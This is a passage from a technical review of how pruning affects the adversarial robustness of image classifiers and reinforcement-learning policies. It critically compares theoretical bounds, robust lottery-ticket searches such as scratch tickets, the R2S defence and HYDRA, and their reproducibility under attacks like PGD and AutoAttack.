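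The bound for a whole network combines the product of the layers' upper bounds with a correction, at most 1, for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up. This correction addresses the problem in the two-layer example above. The bound limits how much an attack can raise the loss. On a two-class version of MNIST, it was about ten times the measured rise, but the two were closely correlated (0.947) across networks of different rank.

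One experiment tested the mechanism directly on an MNIST network with one hidden layer, using a penalty to concentrate the network's singular values while holding the Frobenius norm fixed. Robust accuracy fell as the penalty grew. The adversarial perturbations also lined up with the strongest singular directions and displaced the hidden representation further, as the theory predicts.

The pattern held on larger image classifiers, including ResNet18 and vision transformers. One example is a pretrained Swin Transformer adapted to photographs of house numbers with a penalty that pushed it towards a few dominant rows. Between no penalty and the strongest one, clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.5% and robust accuracy from 38.4% to 8.3%. The main attack was the improved PGD from AutoAttack. ResNet18 showed the same qualitative result under the full AutoAttack and the gradient-free Square Attack,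 so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the loss of robustness.

Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the effect. Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet18s, one with the compressibility penalty and one without, then pruned filters from both. No pruned network beat the unpruned network trained without the penalty in clean or robust accuracy. Under heavy pruning, however, that network's accuracy collapsed on both measures, while the compressible network kept much more of both. Someone who needs a very small network may therefore accept the sensitive directions that come with compressibility in order to prune heavily.

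The theory also covers universal adversarial examples, which are single perturbations that fool a network on many different images. It predicts that larger weights make a network easier to attack image by image, and that a few dominant directions also make it vulnerable to universal examples. The experimental results matched these predictions.

Barsbey and colleagues found that some penalties that encourage sparsity can help robustness in some settings. A penalty on row norms, which also shrinks the weights, slightly improved ResNet18's robustness at very low strengths but reduced it at higher ones. Penalising individual weights could offset the damage from dominant rows under L∞ attacks, but not the damage from dominant singular values under L2 attacks. They also found that grouped kernel pruning, the approach behind SR-GKP, produces smaller layer norms than standard filter pruning without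 adversarial training. This may explain SR-GKP's reported robustness, but the method still lacks an AutoAttack result.

### A certificate for reinforcement learning

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It studies reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy receives an observation, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot, and outputs a probability distribution over actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible. The attacker changes the observation by at most ε, while the environment continues from the true state.

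Let V(s) be the expected reward from state s without an attack, with later rewards counting for less, and Ṽ(s) the same quantity under the best possible attack. For activation functions that never stretch their input, the central theorem is

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\le\alpha\,c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon,\qquad\tilde L=\prod_{\ell}\min\Big\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Big\}$$

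The constant α depends on the rewards, and c depends on how random the policy is. For a matrix, ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute weights, and ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these norms, so it cannot increase L̃ or the bound. The theorem covers deleting individual weights from a feedforward network while the other weights stay fixed. The policy's output must be either a normal distribution with fixed variance or a softmax over a list of actions.

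The title claims more than this. L̃ is an upper limit on sensitivity, and actual sensitivity can rise while the limit falls. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting the −1 lowers this layer's factor in L̃ from 2 to 1.73, but it raises the maximum amount the matrix can stretch a vector from 1.41 to 1.62, because the −1 had been cancelling part of the other weights' effect. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and that a sharper local version does not necessarily decrease when weights are pruned.

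For the robots they tested, the bound is too loose to certify anything. With their discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward per step, yet V and Ṽ cannot differ by more than 200 times that reward. With their action noise of 0.1 and a budget of 0.075, the bound drops below this trivial limit only if L̃ is under 0.034. Such a policy would shift its average action by at most 0.034 when the observation moved by one unit, so it would hardly react to its surroundings.

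A policy can have a small gap between V and Ṽ and still perform badly under attack. Deleting every weight, for example, closes the gap completely because the policy then ignores its observations, but the robot no longer does anything useful. A second theorem accounts for this by adding a penalty for lost performance, which depends on the size of the deleted weights and on how strongly the outputs respond to them. The best sparsity should therefore lie between deleting no weights and deleting all of them.

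### Gains on three simulated robots

Pedley and colleagues looked for that middle range on hopper (one leg), walker2d (two legs) and halfcheetah (a running robot seen from the side). They pruned during training and ran four attacks on the observations. For each pruning rule, they reported the sparsity with the highest average of normal and attacked reward. In the table, 1.00 is the reward of the unpruned network.

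| Robot | Weights deleted | Best sparsity | Reward without attack | Average reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Smallest | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Hopper | Random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Walker2d | Smallest | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Walker2d | Random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Halfcheetah | Smallest | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Halfcheetah | Random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 |

Gains of 23% to 37% are substantial, but they are weaker evidence for moderate sparsity than they appear. Pedley and colleagues put the best range at 30–50% for hopper and walker2d and 50–70% for halfcheetah, and only some of these results fall within those ranges. They call random pruning the least reliable rule, yet it has the highest average under attack on all three robots. Choosing the best sparsity after seeing the rewards also inflates every result.

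In practice, pruning sometimes hurt, and results varied a lot between training runs. In a comparison based on the worst of five runs, nine of the twelve combinations of robot and pruning rule did no better than the unpruned baseline, and deleting the smallest weights on walker2d reached only 53% of the baseline. How bad these figures are depends on whether the baseline was also a worst run, which is unclear. A variant of magnitude pruning scored only 0.90 on walker2d, with and without attacks, even at its best sparsity.

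The pruned networks and the baseline were both trained with a penalty on how much the policy's actions change at the worst nearby observation. So the main results combine pruning with a form of adversarial training, which is meaning (d). On hopper, pruning also helped without the penalty, which is more relevant to anyone hoping to avoid adversarial training.

### How both theories can be right

The bounds of Pedley and colleagues and of Barsbey and colleagues concern different questions. Suppose a layer multiplies each of four coordinates by 1. It leaves the length of every vector unchanged, and its Frobenius norm is 2. Deleting two of the four weights reduces the Frobenius norm to 1.41, but the most the layer can stretch a vector is still a factor of 1. Pedley and colleagues' theorem covers this case, where pruning only removes weights and the bound cannot rise.

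Suppose further training enlarges the two surviving weights until the Frobenius norm is back at 2. Each weight is then 1.41, and the layer can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 1.41. Barsbey and colleagues compare layers this way, holding the overall size of the weights constant and changing only their distribution. A pruned network that must reproduce the same outputs with fewer neurons may well need larger weights, and Pedley and colleagues themselves note that training can push L̃ back up.

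The kind of pruning differs too. Pedley and colleagues delete individual weights, while the harm that Barsbey and colleagues describe comes from a few dominant neurons or directions, which scattered deletions need not produce. In practice, it makes sense to measure the layer norms after the last round of fine-tuning, since a guarantee that holds at the moment of deletion no longer applies by then.

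### The capacity argument

Network capacity, like layer norms, is a reason to expect a limit to useful pruning. Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs more capacity than an ordinary one because its decision boundary is more complicated. The boundary has to keep every perturbed input in a box around each image on the correct side, not just the image itself.

Three points in a plane show how removing weights can hurt robustness. Class A has points at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one point at (2, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes, and a single linear unit can represent it. With an L∞ budget of 0.8, each point becomes a square extending 0.8 in every direction. The squares don't overlap, but no straight line can separate the classes because the B square lies between the A squares and its bottom edge is below their top edges. A vertical strip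 from 1 to 3 on the horizontal axis does separate them, and a ReLU network can represent its two edges with two hidden units. Deleting one of those units would leave enough capacity to separate the original points but not the squares.

This agrees with the collapse of robustness before clean accuracy in Guo and colleagues' networks and in Merkle and colleagues' heavily pruned ones. But those networks had only ordinary training, so they had probably never learned a robust boundary that pruning could destroy, and sensitive directions or shrinking margins could explain their losses just as well. Capacity is a more convincing explanation when an adversarially trained network loses robustness under pruning.

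The argument is also consistent with Jordao and Pedrini's view that ordinary networks have more capacity than they need. A large network can represent the strip, but ordinary training doesn't favor the strip over the line, since both classify the three points correctly. Deleting weights on the basis of those three points doesn't favor it either. The two boundaries give different classifications only at perturbed points, so a procedure for finding the strip has to use such points, whether it changes the weights or only the mask.

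## Can an untrained network be made robust by choosing which weights to keep?

A mask search can use adversarial examples even when the weights are untrained. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) gave image classifiers random weights, froze them and searched for a mask that left a sub-network resistant to PGD attacks. They reported that some of these robust scratch tickets were almost as robust as adversarially trained networks. Later attempts to repeat this on CIFAR-10 have been less successful, and one had very poor results.

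### How the search works

The search minimises the min-max expression given earlier for meaning (b). Every weight has a score as well as a value, and the search repeats four steps for each batch of images:

1. Keep the weights with the highest scores in each layer, up to a fixed share such as 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. Attack the resulting sub-network with PGD-7.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images and, from it, a gradient for every score, including the scores of deleted weights.
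4. Adjust the scores and leave the weights as they are.

On CIFAR-10 this goes on for 160 epochs, after which Fu and colleagues keep the final mask and discard the scores.

The third step has a technical obstacle. A mask entry changes only when one score overtakes another, so a tiny change in a score usually has no effect and its true gradient is zero. Fu and colleagues got around this with edge-popup, an algorithm that Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, had developed for ordinary images. When edge-popup computes gradients, it treats each mask entry as if it were equal to the score, a shortcut known as a straight-through gradient. Consider a weight w that carries the output Z of one neuron into the input I of the next. Its score changes by

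$$s \leftarrow s-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,w\,Z$$

where α is the learning rate. Suppose a neuron has four incoming weights of equal size, and the sub-network keeps two of them. On an attacked image, ∂L/∂I is −1, so the loss would fall if the neuron's input rose. With α = 0.1, each score changes by 0.1 × wZ.

| Weight w | Incoming value Z | wZ | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
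| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 (kept) | 0.570 (kept) |
| −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.40 (kept) | 0.365 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 0.520 (kept) |
| −0.7 | 1.5 | −1.05 | 0.20 | 0.095 |

The third weight replaces the second, and the neuron's input rises from 0.35 to 2.10. No weight has changed its value.

Ramanujan and colleagues proved that a swap like this lowers the loss on the current batch, provided the loss is smooth enough. One weight overtakes another only if its score rose by more, which means its contribution wZ moves the neuron's input further in the direction that lowers the loss. In the robust version of the search, this guarantee covers only the adversarial examples that PGD has already computed. When PGD then attacks the new sub-network, it may find examples with a higher loss.

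### Why a robust sub-network should exist

Ramanujan and colleagues gave an informal argument for expecting good sub-networks in a random network. Let q be the probability that a given sub-network has weights close enough to those of a good trained network. If we treat the network's S sub-networks as independent, the probability that none is close enough is (1 − q)^S. With q at one in a million and ten million sub-networks, this probability is about 0.00005, and S grows very quickly with the network's width. But sub-networks share weights, so they aren't independent, and the argument doesn't determine how wide the network must be.

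According to *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026), Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that a random network contains a sub-network that approximates a given smaller network if the random one is larger by a polynomial factor. Later proofs require far less extra size. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) cites a proof by Pensia and colleagues for ReLU networks of width n and depth l, in which the random network has to be only twice as deep and wider by a factor on the order of log(nl).

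The random network needs only a little extra width because several random weights can add up to approximately one chosen weight. Suppose the small network has a connection of weight 0.70, and the random network has five parallel paths in its place, with weights 0.92, −0.55, 0.41, 0.34 and −0.18. Keeping the first, second and fourth gives 0.71. Five paths have 32 subsets to choose from, ten have 1,024 and twenty have over a million. Each additional path doubles the number of subsets, which roughly halves the typical error.

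These theorems are about approximation, but robustness follows from them in a few lines. Let f be a small network that is already robust and g the sub-network that approximates it. Suppose that at every image x′ within the budget ε of an image x, each output of g is within η of the matching output of f, and f's score for the correct class y exceeds its score for any other class k by more than 2η. Then

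$$g_y(x')-g_k(x')\;\ge\;\big(f_y(x')-\eta\big)-\big(f_k(x')+\eta\big)\;=\;f_y(x')-f_k(x')-2\eta\;>\;0$$

and g also classifies every x′ correctly. For example, if the outputs agree within 0.1 and f's margin never drops below 0.3, g's margin never drops below 0.1. It would not be enough for the networks to agree on the unperturbed images, because an attacker could look for a point where they differ. But Christopherson and colleagues define a strong lottery ticket, their name for such an untrained sub-network, by its largest error over a whole region of inputs. That region can include every possible image.

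The argument doesn't show how to find the sub-network. It also assumes that a small robust network exists to be approximated, and that the random network is considerably larger. For a network 512 units wide and 18 layers deep, log(nl) is about 9 before any constant factor. The theorems therefore don't explain how a fifth of a random ResNet18 could nearly match a full, adversarially trained ResNet18, as Fu and colleagues reported.

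### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, a sub-network that kept 20% of an untrained ResNet18's weights came close to an adversarially trained dense ResNet18. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, the dense network's accuracy was 50.19% and the sub-network's was 2.08 points lower. On clean images, the dense network's accuracy was 81.73% and the sub-network's was 2.43 points lower. Other sub-networks came similarly close when they kept between 5% and 40% of the weights. Those that keep more than 60% are too similar to the full random network, whose accuracy is close to chance.

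Larger random networks gave better tickets. A ticket that kept 10% of WideResNet32's weights was 1.14 points more robust than the adversarially trained ResNet18, although it had 60% fewer weights than ResNet18.

On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues searched for tickets using a single-step attack from a random starting point. The table compares these tickets with an adversarially trained ResNet18 that has about as many weights.

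| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean / robust accuracy at 2/255 | Clean / robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 11.17 | 56.25 / 37.09 | 50.41 / 25.46 |
| ResNet50 ticket, 40% kept | 9.41 | 53.84 / 35.24 | 46.36 / 21.99 |
| ResNet101 ticket, 25% kept | 10.62 | 60.56 / 40.65 | 54.84 / 26.68 |

The ResNet101 ticket is better than the trained network in every column. But it comes from a random network with about 42 million weights and 101 layers, and the comparison doesn't include an adversarially trained ResNet101. So choosing weights from a large random network can beat training a small one, but these results don't show how it compares with training the large one.

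Fu and colleagues tried four ways of setting the starting weights and found tickets with each. The most robust tickets came from the signed Kaiming constant, which gives every weight in a layer a random sign and the same size, √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to each neuron.

The mask also depends on the particular weights it was made for. In networks that kept 5% to 20% of their weights, Fu and colleagues replaced the surviving weights with new random ones and trained them adversarially. The resulting networks were at best about as robust as the untrained tickets, and some were less robust. Adversarial training from the original random weights usually helped, but it added at most 3.52 points when 1% to 20% of the weights remained.

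Tickets were less robust when the search deleted whole rows or kernels (the small grids of weights that make up a filter) instead of individual weights. When it deleted whole channels, Fu and colleagues found no ticket with decent robustness. They suggest that a large block of random weights is unlikely to be useful as a whole. The robustness lost to structured pruning limits how much faster the tickets can run on ordinary hardware.

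### Attempts to reproduce the CIFAR-10 results

Robust scratch tickets did by far the worst of the ten unstructured methods that Piras and colleagues tested on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10. At 90% sparsity, the tickets scored 14.31% under AutoAttack, while the other nine scored between 41.10% and 46.49%. Piras and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results, with a discrepancy of about 15 points.

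AutoAttack being stricter than PGD does not explain the rest of the gap. The survey lists this method as never tested with AutoAttack, but the appendix of Fu and colleagues' paper contains AutoAttack results, and the ResNet18 ticket with 90% sparsity scored 45.30%. The two figures differ by 31 points even though they are for the same architecture, sparsity, attack and budget.

The ResNet18 ticket of Piras and colleagues classified only 60.92% of clean images correctly, which suggests that the search itself went wrong.

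In *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) independently tested the public code at 99% sparsity and also developed their own version, with weights of +1 and −1. The table lists their AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 alongside the others, all at 8/255.

| Who ran the search | Network | Sparsity | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | ResNet18 | 90% | 45.30% |
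| Piras and colleagues | ResNet18 | 90% | 14.31% |
| Piras and colleagues | ResNet18 | 99% | 15.16% |
| Liu and colleagues, public code | ResNet18 | 99% | 31.98% |
| Liu and colleagues, public code | ResNet34 | 99% | 34.95% |
| Liu and colleagues, own version, equal share kept in every layer | ResNet34 | 90% | 42.13% |

At 99% sparsity, Liu and colleagues got more than twice the robust accuracy that Piras and colleagues did with the same architecture. Their own version at 90% came close to the original result, but used a larger network and an extra normalisation layer. Piras and colleagues also had much more success on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. A VGG16 ticket at 90% sparsity scored 43.99% there, sixth of ten methods and 0.01 points behind the fifth.

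The 14.31% therefore looks more like the result of a failed search than a fair measure of what the method can do. Still, the method is hard to rely on when different users get such different results. Nobody in this group has independently reproduced the 45.30% with the original code.

Fu and colleagues' own AutoAttack scores are somewhat less favourable than their headline result. The ticket that trailed the dense network by 2.08 points under PGD trailed it by 3.84 points under AutoAttack, at 42.55% against 46.39%. The dense network's score is plausible, because the adversarially trained ResNet18s that Piras and colleagues started from scored in the same range. However, raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 12/255 reduced the dense network's score by only 5.26 points, which is oddly little. If Fu and colleagues tested the same network at both budgets, the attack at 12/255 may not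 have been working properly.

### Random weights of +1 and −1

Liu and colleagues wanted networks that take up very little memory, so they gave every weight the value +1 or −1 and kept only 1% of the weights. If the signs and the mask are the same, these values produce the same predictions as the signed Kaiming constant. This is because a normalisation layer after each convolution in their networks cancels any change in the overall size of that convolution's weights, and multiplying all the final layer's weights by the same positive factor doesn't change which class has the highest score.

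However, the size of the weights affects the search. With 512 units feeding the last layer, weights of ±1 make the output scores 16 times larger than the signed Kaiming constant would. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then vanishes on images the network classifies correctly, much as Croce and Hein found when PGD attacked networks with very large output scores. On misclassified images, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers becomes far too large. Liu and colleagues solved this by normalising the output scores, which raised their best ResNet34 result under AutoAttack from 41.01% to 45.06%.

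They also changed how many weights each layer keeps. Fu and colleagues kept the same share everywhere, but at 99% sparsity this leaves only 17 of the 1,728 weights in a typical first layer. Liu and colleagues instead let the number kept, mᵢ, grow more slowly than the layer's size nᵢ:

$$m_i=c\,n_i^{\,p},\qquad 0\le p\le 1$$

The constant c is the same for every layer, and its value follows from the total number of weights to keep. Every layer keeps the same share of its weights when p = 1 and the same number when p = 0. Suppose a network has two layers, with 1,728 and 589,824 weights, and keeps 1% of the total. For p = 1 the layers keep 17 and 5,898 weights, and for p = 0.5 they keep about 304 and 5,612. On ResNet34 at 99% sparsity, p = 0.1 worked best, with 44.88% robust accuracy, about 10 points more than the 34.57% for p = 1 under otherwise equal settings.

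The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for tickets with 1% of the weights and for adversarially trained dense networks. Each dense network's figure is the better of its results with and without the extra normalisation layer. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data and network | Budget | Untrained ±1 weights, 1% kept | Trained ±1 weights, dense | Trained ordinary weights, dense |
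|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 8/255 | 39.65 | 39.86 | 42.25 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 8/255 | 45.06 | 40.34 | 43.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 8/255 | 42.72 | 37.25 | 44.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 4/255 | 34.83 | 32.98 | 36.63 |
| ImageNet100, ResNet34 | 2/255 | 33.04 | 35.36 | 55.14 |

On the small CIFAR images, the tickets are within 3 points of ordinary adversarial training, and the ResNet34 ticket beats it on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. However, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust accuracy, brought a dense ResNet34 to 49.07% on CIFAR-10, 4 points above the ticket. On ImageNet100, the ticket is 22 points behind ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial training with ±1 weights is almost as far behind there, so most of the loss probably comes from restricting the weights to two values, not from leaving them untrained.

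The masks also had more structure than Fu and colleagues' failure with whole channels might suggest. In one layer with 256 input and 256 output channels, the search deleted 40% of the channels entirely, though nothing in the method requires this. Random deletion at the same sparsity would almost never delete even one whole channel. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that structured pruning of random networks may be possible, but they leave it to future work.

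### Newer ways of finding the mask

Christopherson and colleagues see choosing how many weights to keep in each layer as the main obstacle to finding strong tickets in general. Even a three-layer network with 950 weights allows more than 18 million such choices. The existence theorems imply that some good choice exists but don't identify it.

Their method, double-scoring, lets the search determine how many weights each layer keeps. It ranks the scores of a layer's weights together with an equal number of dummy scores that belong to no weight, and keeps the weights whose scores fall in the top half of the combined list. Suppose a layer's four weights have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the dummy scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05. The top four are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so the layer keeps two weights. If the search raises the third weight's score from 0.2 to 0.65, the layer keeps three.

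On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, double-scoring reached 78.03% accuracy when it deleted 90% of the weights, almost the same as the 77.73% for edge-popup at 90% sparsity. Double-scoring reached 82.74% when it was set to 90% sparsity, but at that setting it deleted only 81.3% of the weights. Its clearer advantage is that it depends less on choosing the right sparsity in advance.

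Tsayag and Lindenbaum replaced the straight-through gradient with one that follows directly from the loss. Each weight passes through a gate with a value between 0 and 1, computed as

$$z=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \mu+\epsilon)\big)$$

Here μ is a learned number and ϵ is random noise, not a perturbation budget. The noise smooths out the jump between deleting and keeping a weight, so the average loss has a usable gradient. A penalty on the expected number of open gates makes the network sparse. At the end, the method keeps the weights with positive μ. A Wide-ResNet50 with 90.5% sparsity reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while edge-popup had reached that accuracy only at 50% sparsity.

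Edge-popup can do much better than that comparison suggests. Liu and colleagues had already used it, with their own division of weights among layers, to reach 93.99% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with 1% of a ResNet34's weights, though their search was much longer. Both 2026 methods were designed for accuracy on ordinary images, so we don't yet know whether they would find better robust tickets. Testing this would require computing the same scores or gates on PGD examples.

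### Switching between tickets at random

Fu and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples made for one ticket often fail against another with a different sparsity, even though both come from the same random network. Their defence, Random RST Switch (R2S), uses this by having the defender pick one of six tickets at random for each prediction. The tickets keep between 5% and 30% of the weights. In the standard test, the attacker also picks one of the six at random and computes adversarial examples for it, so the attacker and defender usually pick different tickets.

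A high score in this test could simply mean that the attacker targeted the wrong network. Stochastic activation pruning, the randomised defence described earlier, failed once Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over its random choices. The same average is easy to compute for R2S because it has only six possible choices.

Suppose two colour values matter, and the loss gradient is (1, 2) for ticket A and (−3, 2) for ticket B. An attack on A alone raises both values by ε, which raises A's loss by 3ε but lowers B's by ε. The average gradient is (−1, 2), so an attack on the average lowers the first value by ε and raises the second by ε. This raises both losses, A's by ε and B's by 5ε.

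Fu and colleagues ran this averaged attack and another that targets the average of the six tickets' predictions. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

| Attack | ResNet18, dense | ResNet18, R2S | WideResNet32, dense | WideResNet32, R2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 on one ticket | 50.19 | 63.93 | 52.27 | 67.55 |
| PGD-20 with averaged gradients | – | 57.59 | – | 64.98 |
| PGD-20 on averaged predictions | – | 59.05 | – | 62.10 |
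| AutoAttack on one ticket | 46.39 | 51.92 | 49.66 | 56.06 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that R2S remains robust, because both adaptive attacks left its accuracy at least 7 points above that of the dense network under PGD. However, AutoAttack reduced R2S's accuracy more than either adaptive attack did, even though it targeted only one ticket. An attacker who knows all six tickets can always ignore five, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as an attack on one. The adaptive attacks were evidently too weak, probably because both relied on PGD. Running AutoAttack against all six tickets together would be a better test.

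The AutoAttack scores limit how much R2S can have gained. If the attacker has to choose an image before the defender picks a ticket, R2S is at least as robust as its tickets are on average, because an image made to fool several tickets can't work better against any of them than one made for that ticket alone. Four of the six ResNet18 tickets have published AutoAttack scores, which average 44.7%. If those scores are accurate and the other two tickets are similar, the robust accuracy of R2S on ResNet18 is between about 45% and 52%. The dense network scored 46.39%, so the true gain could be anything from nothing to about 5 points, while clean accuracy fell by 4.24 points.

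Even this assumes that the attacker gets only one try. An image that fools one ticket in six has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

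## Do trained networks contain robust sub-networks, and is finding them a form of adversarial training?

A mask search can also start from a network already trained on ordinary images. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that half the weights of one such network, with their values unchanged, make a fairly robust classifier. Researchers disagree about whether such a search replaces adversarial training or is another form of it.

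### A robust half of a normally trained VGG16

HYDRA is mainly a compression method. It trains a network adversarially, uses adversarial examples to find a mask, and then trains the surviving weights adversarially again. For the hidden sub-network experiment, Sehwag and colleagues replaced the first step with ordinary training and skipped the last.

Their parent network was a VGG16 with 15.3 million weights. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10 it had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. They froze its weights and searched for a mask that kept half of them, adjusting a score for every weight by the edge-popup method of Ramanujan and colleagues. The scores started in proportion to the weights:

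$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}}}\cdot\frac{\theta_i}{\max_j|\theta_j|}$$

The fan-in is the number of inputs to each unit, and the maximum is taken over the weights in the same layer. If the fan-in is 600 and the layer's largest weight is 0.5, a weight of −0.2 starts with a score of 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.04. The method keeps the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values, so the search starts with the mask that ordinary magnitude pruning would choose and then improves it.

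The resulting sub-network had 43.5% robust accuracy without fine-tuning, compared with 51.9% for a full, adversarially trained VGG16. The attack was 50-step PGD, run from ten random starting points per image. The stricter AutoAttack lowered the adversarially trained VGG16 to 48.3%, but Sehwag and colleagues reported AutoAttack results only for that network and a compressed, fine-tuned one, not for the hidden sub-network. The untrained ResNet18 ticket of Fu and colleagues lost about 5.6 points between 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. If the hidden sub-network lost 4 to 6 points, it would score around 38% to 40%, which is still a very large change from zero.

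Sehwag and colleagues also searched two other parent networks, one trained adversarially and one by randomized smoothing, which teaches a network to give stable answers when random noise is added. They repeated each search with ordinary images in place of adversarial ones. The two scores in each row below belong to different sub-networks, and the table gives only the score each search was designed to raise.

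| How the parent was trained | Clean accuracy after a search on ordinary images | Robust accuracy after a search on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.0% | 43.5% |
| Adversarial training | 94.1% | 51.4% |
| Randomized smoothing | 93.7% | 48.8% |

The clean accuracies in the middle column are as surprising as the results in the right one. The adversarially trained parent had a clean accuracy of 82.7%, and deleting half its weights raised this to 94.1%, within a percentage point of ordinary training. So the search can recover nearly all the clean accuracy that a robust network lost through adversarial training, or give a fragile network most of the robustness of an adversarially trained one. It is therefore doing much more than removing useless parts.

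NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference that accepted *HYDRA* (2020), published the paper's reviews, and the reviewers disagreed about this experiment. One thought that the robust sub-networks deserved further study. Another questioned their relevance, saying that finding them without training would have been useful, but "when we do training this is pretty much like doing pruning".

### Random, normally trained and adversarially trained parents

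Fu and colleagues found that sub-networks from adversarially trained parents were the most robust, followed by those from random parents and then those from normally trained parents. If ordinary training had built robust parts into a network, we would expect sub-networks from normally trained parents to be more robust than those from random ones.

HYDRA's results agree with part of this order, since the adversarially trained parent gave a sub-network 7.9 points more robust than the normally trained parent did. Sehwag and colleagues did not include a random parent. Fu and colleagues' random ResNet18 ticket had about 48% robust accuracy under PGD, higher than 43.5%, but the architecture, attack and share of weights kept were all different.

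Fu and colleagues explain the order by how far a small change to an image moves the network's internal features, the numbers that its later layers use to classify the image. They suggest that ordinary training fits the weights so closely to clean images that two nearly identical inputs can produce very different features. Random weights have not been fitted to anything, so they exaggerate small differences less, and adversarial training adjusts the weights to suppress them. A search in a normally trained parent would then have to undo some of the sensitivity added by ordinary training before it could make progress.

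They checked this on dense ResNet18s for CIFAR-10, by adding random noise to images and measuring the distance between the features with and without it. The distances fit the explanation, but the test is a weak one for two reasons:

- Random noise is a poor stand-in for an attack, as the example based on Barsbey and colleagues' theory showed.
- The measurements concern the parents before any pruning. A search discards most of a parent's sub-networks, and the one it keeps may treat small changes quite differently from the parent.

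A useful control would be to shuffle the weights of a normally trained parent within each layer before the search, which keeps their sizes and signs but destroys their arrangement. If the shuffled parent gave better sub-networks than the original, the learned arrangement would be the obstacle. If it did equally badly, the distribution of weight sizes would be a more likely cause. That is also plausible, because Fu and colleagues got their best tickets from weights that all had the same size within a layer.

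### The same min-max problem over a smaller set

Fu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training of the weights is not essential for robustness. Liu and colleagues, who found robust tickets among random weights of +1 and −1, say their search follows a "fundamentally different philosophy" from adversarial training because it looks for a robust structure of connections and leaves the parameters unchanged. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) also contrasts their method with adversarial training.

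The opposing view is that choosing connections is just another way of setting weights. Its best-known statement comes from a study of clean accuracy, Zhou, Lan and colleagues' *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), which has a section titled "masking is training". Applied to robustness, the argument is easiest to see with the two objectives next to each other:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{adversarial training:}\quad &\min_{\theta\in\mathbb{R}^p}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)\\[4pt]
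\text{mask search:}\quad &\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^p,\ \|m\|_0=k}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta_0\odot m,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)
\end{aligned}$$

Here θ₀ is the list of the parent's frozen weights. To the right of the first "min", the two problems differ only in the weights that the network uses. In adversarial training, these can be any list of p real numbers. In the mask search, they must match θ₀ in k places and be zero everywhere else, so the search solves the adversarial training problem over a very large but finite set of weights.

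Adversarial training can choose any weights, including those of every masked network, so the best mask can't have a lower adversarial loss on the training images than the best weights. When a ticket still does better on test images, as Liu and colleagues' ResNet34 did on CIFAR-10, either the optimiser found a better solution among the masked networks than it had found without that restriction, or the solution generalised better to new images. Both would be good reasons to use a mask search, but neither requires a different source of robustness.

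The two methods also take very similar steps. Ordinary training changes a weight w in proportion to the gradient ∂L/∂w. Written in the same terms, the edge-popup gradient given earlier is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\approx w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

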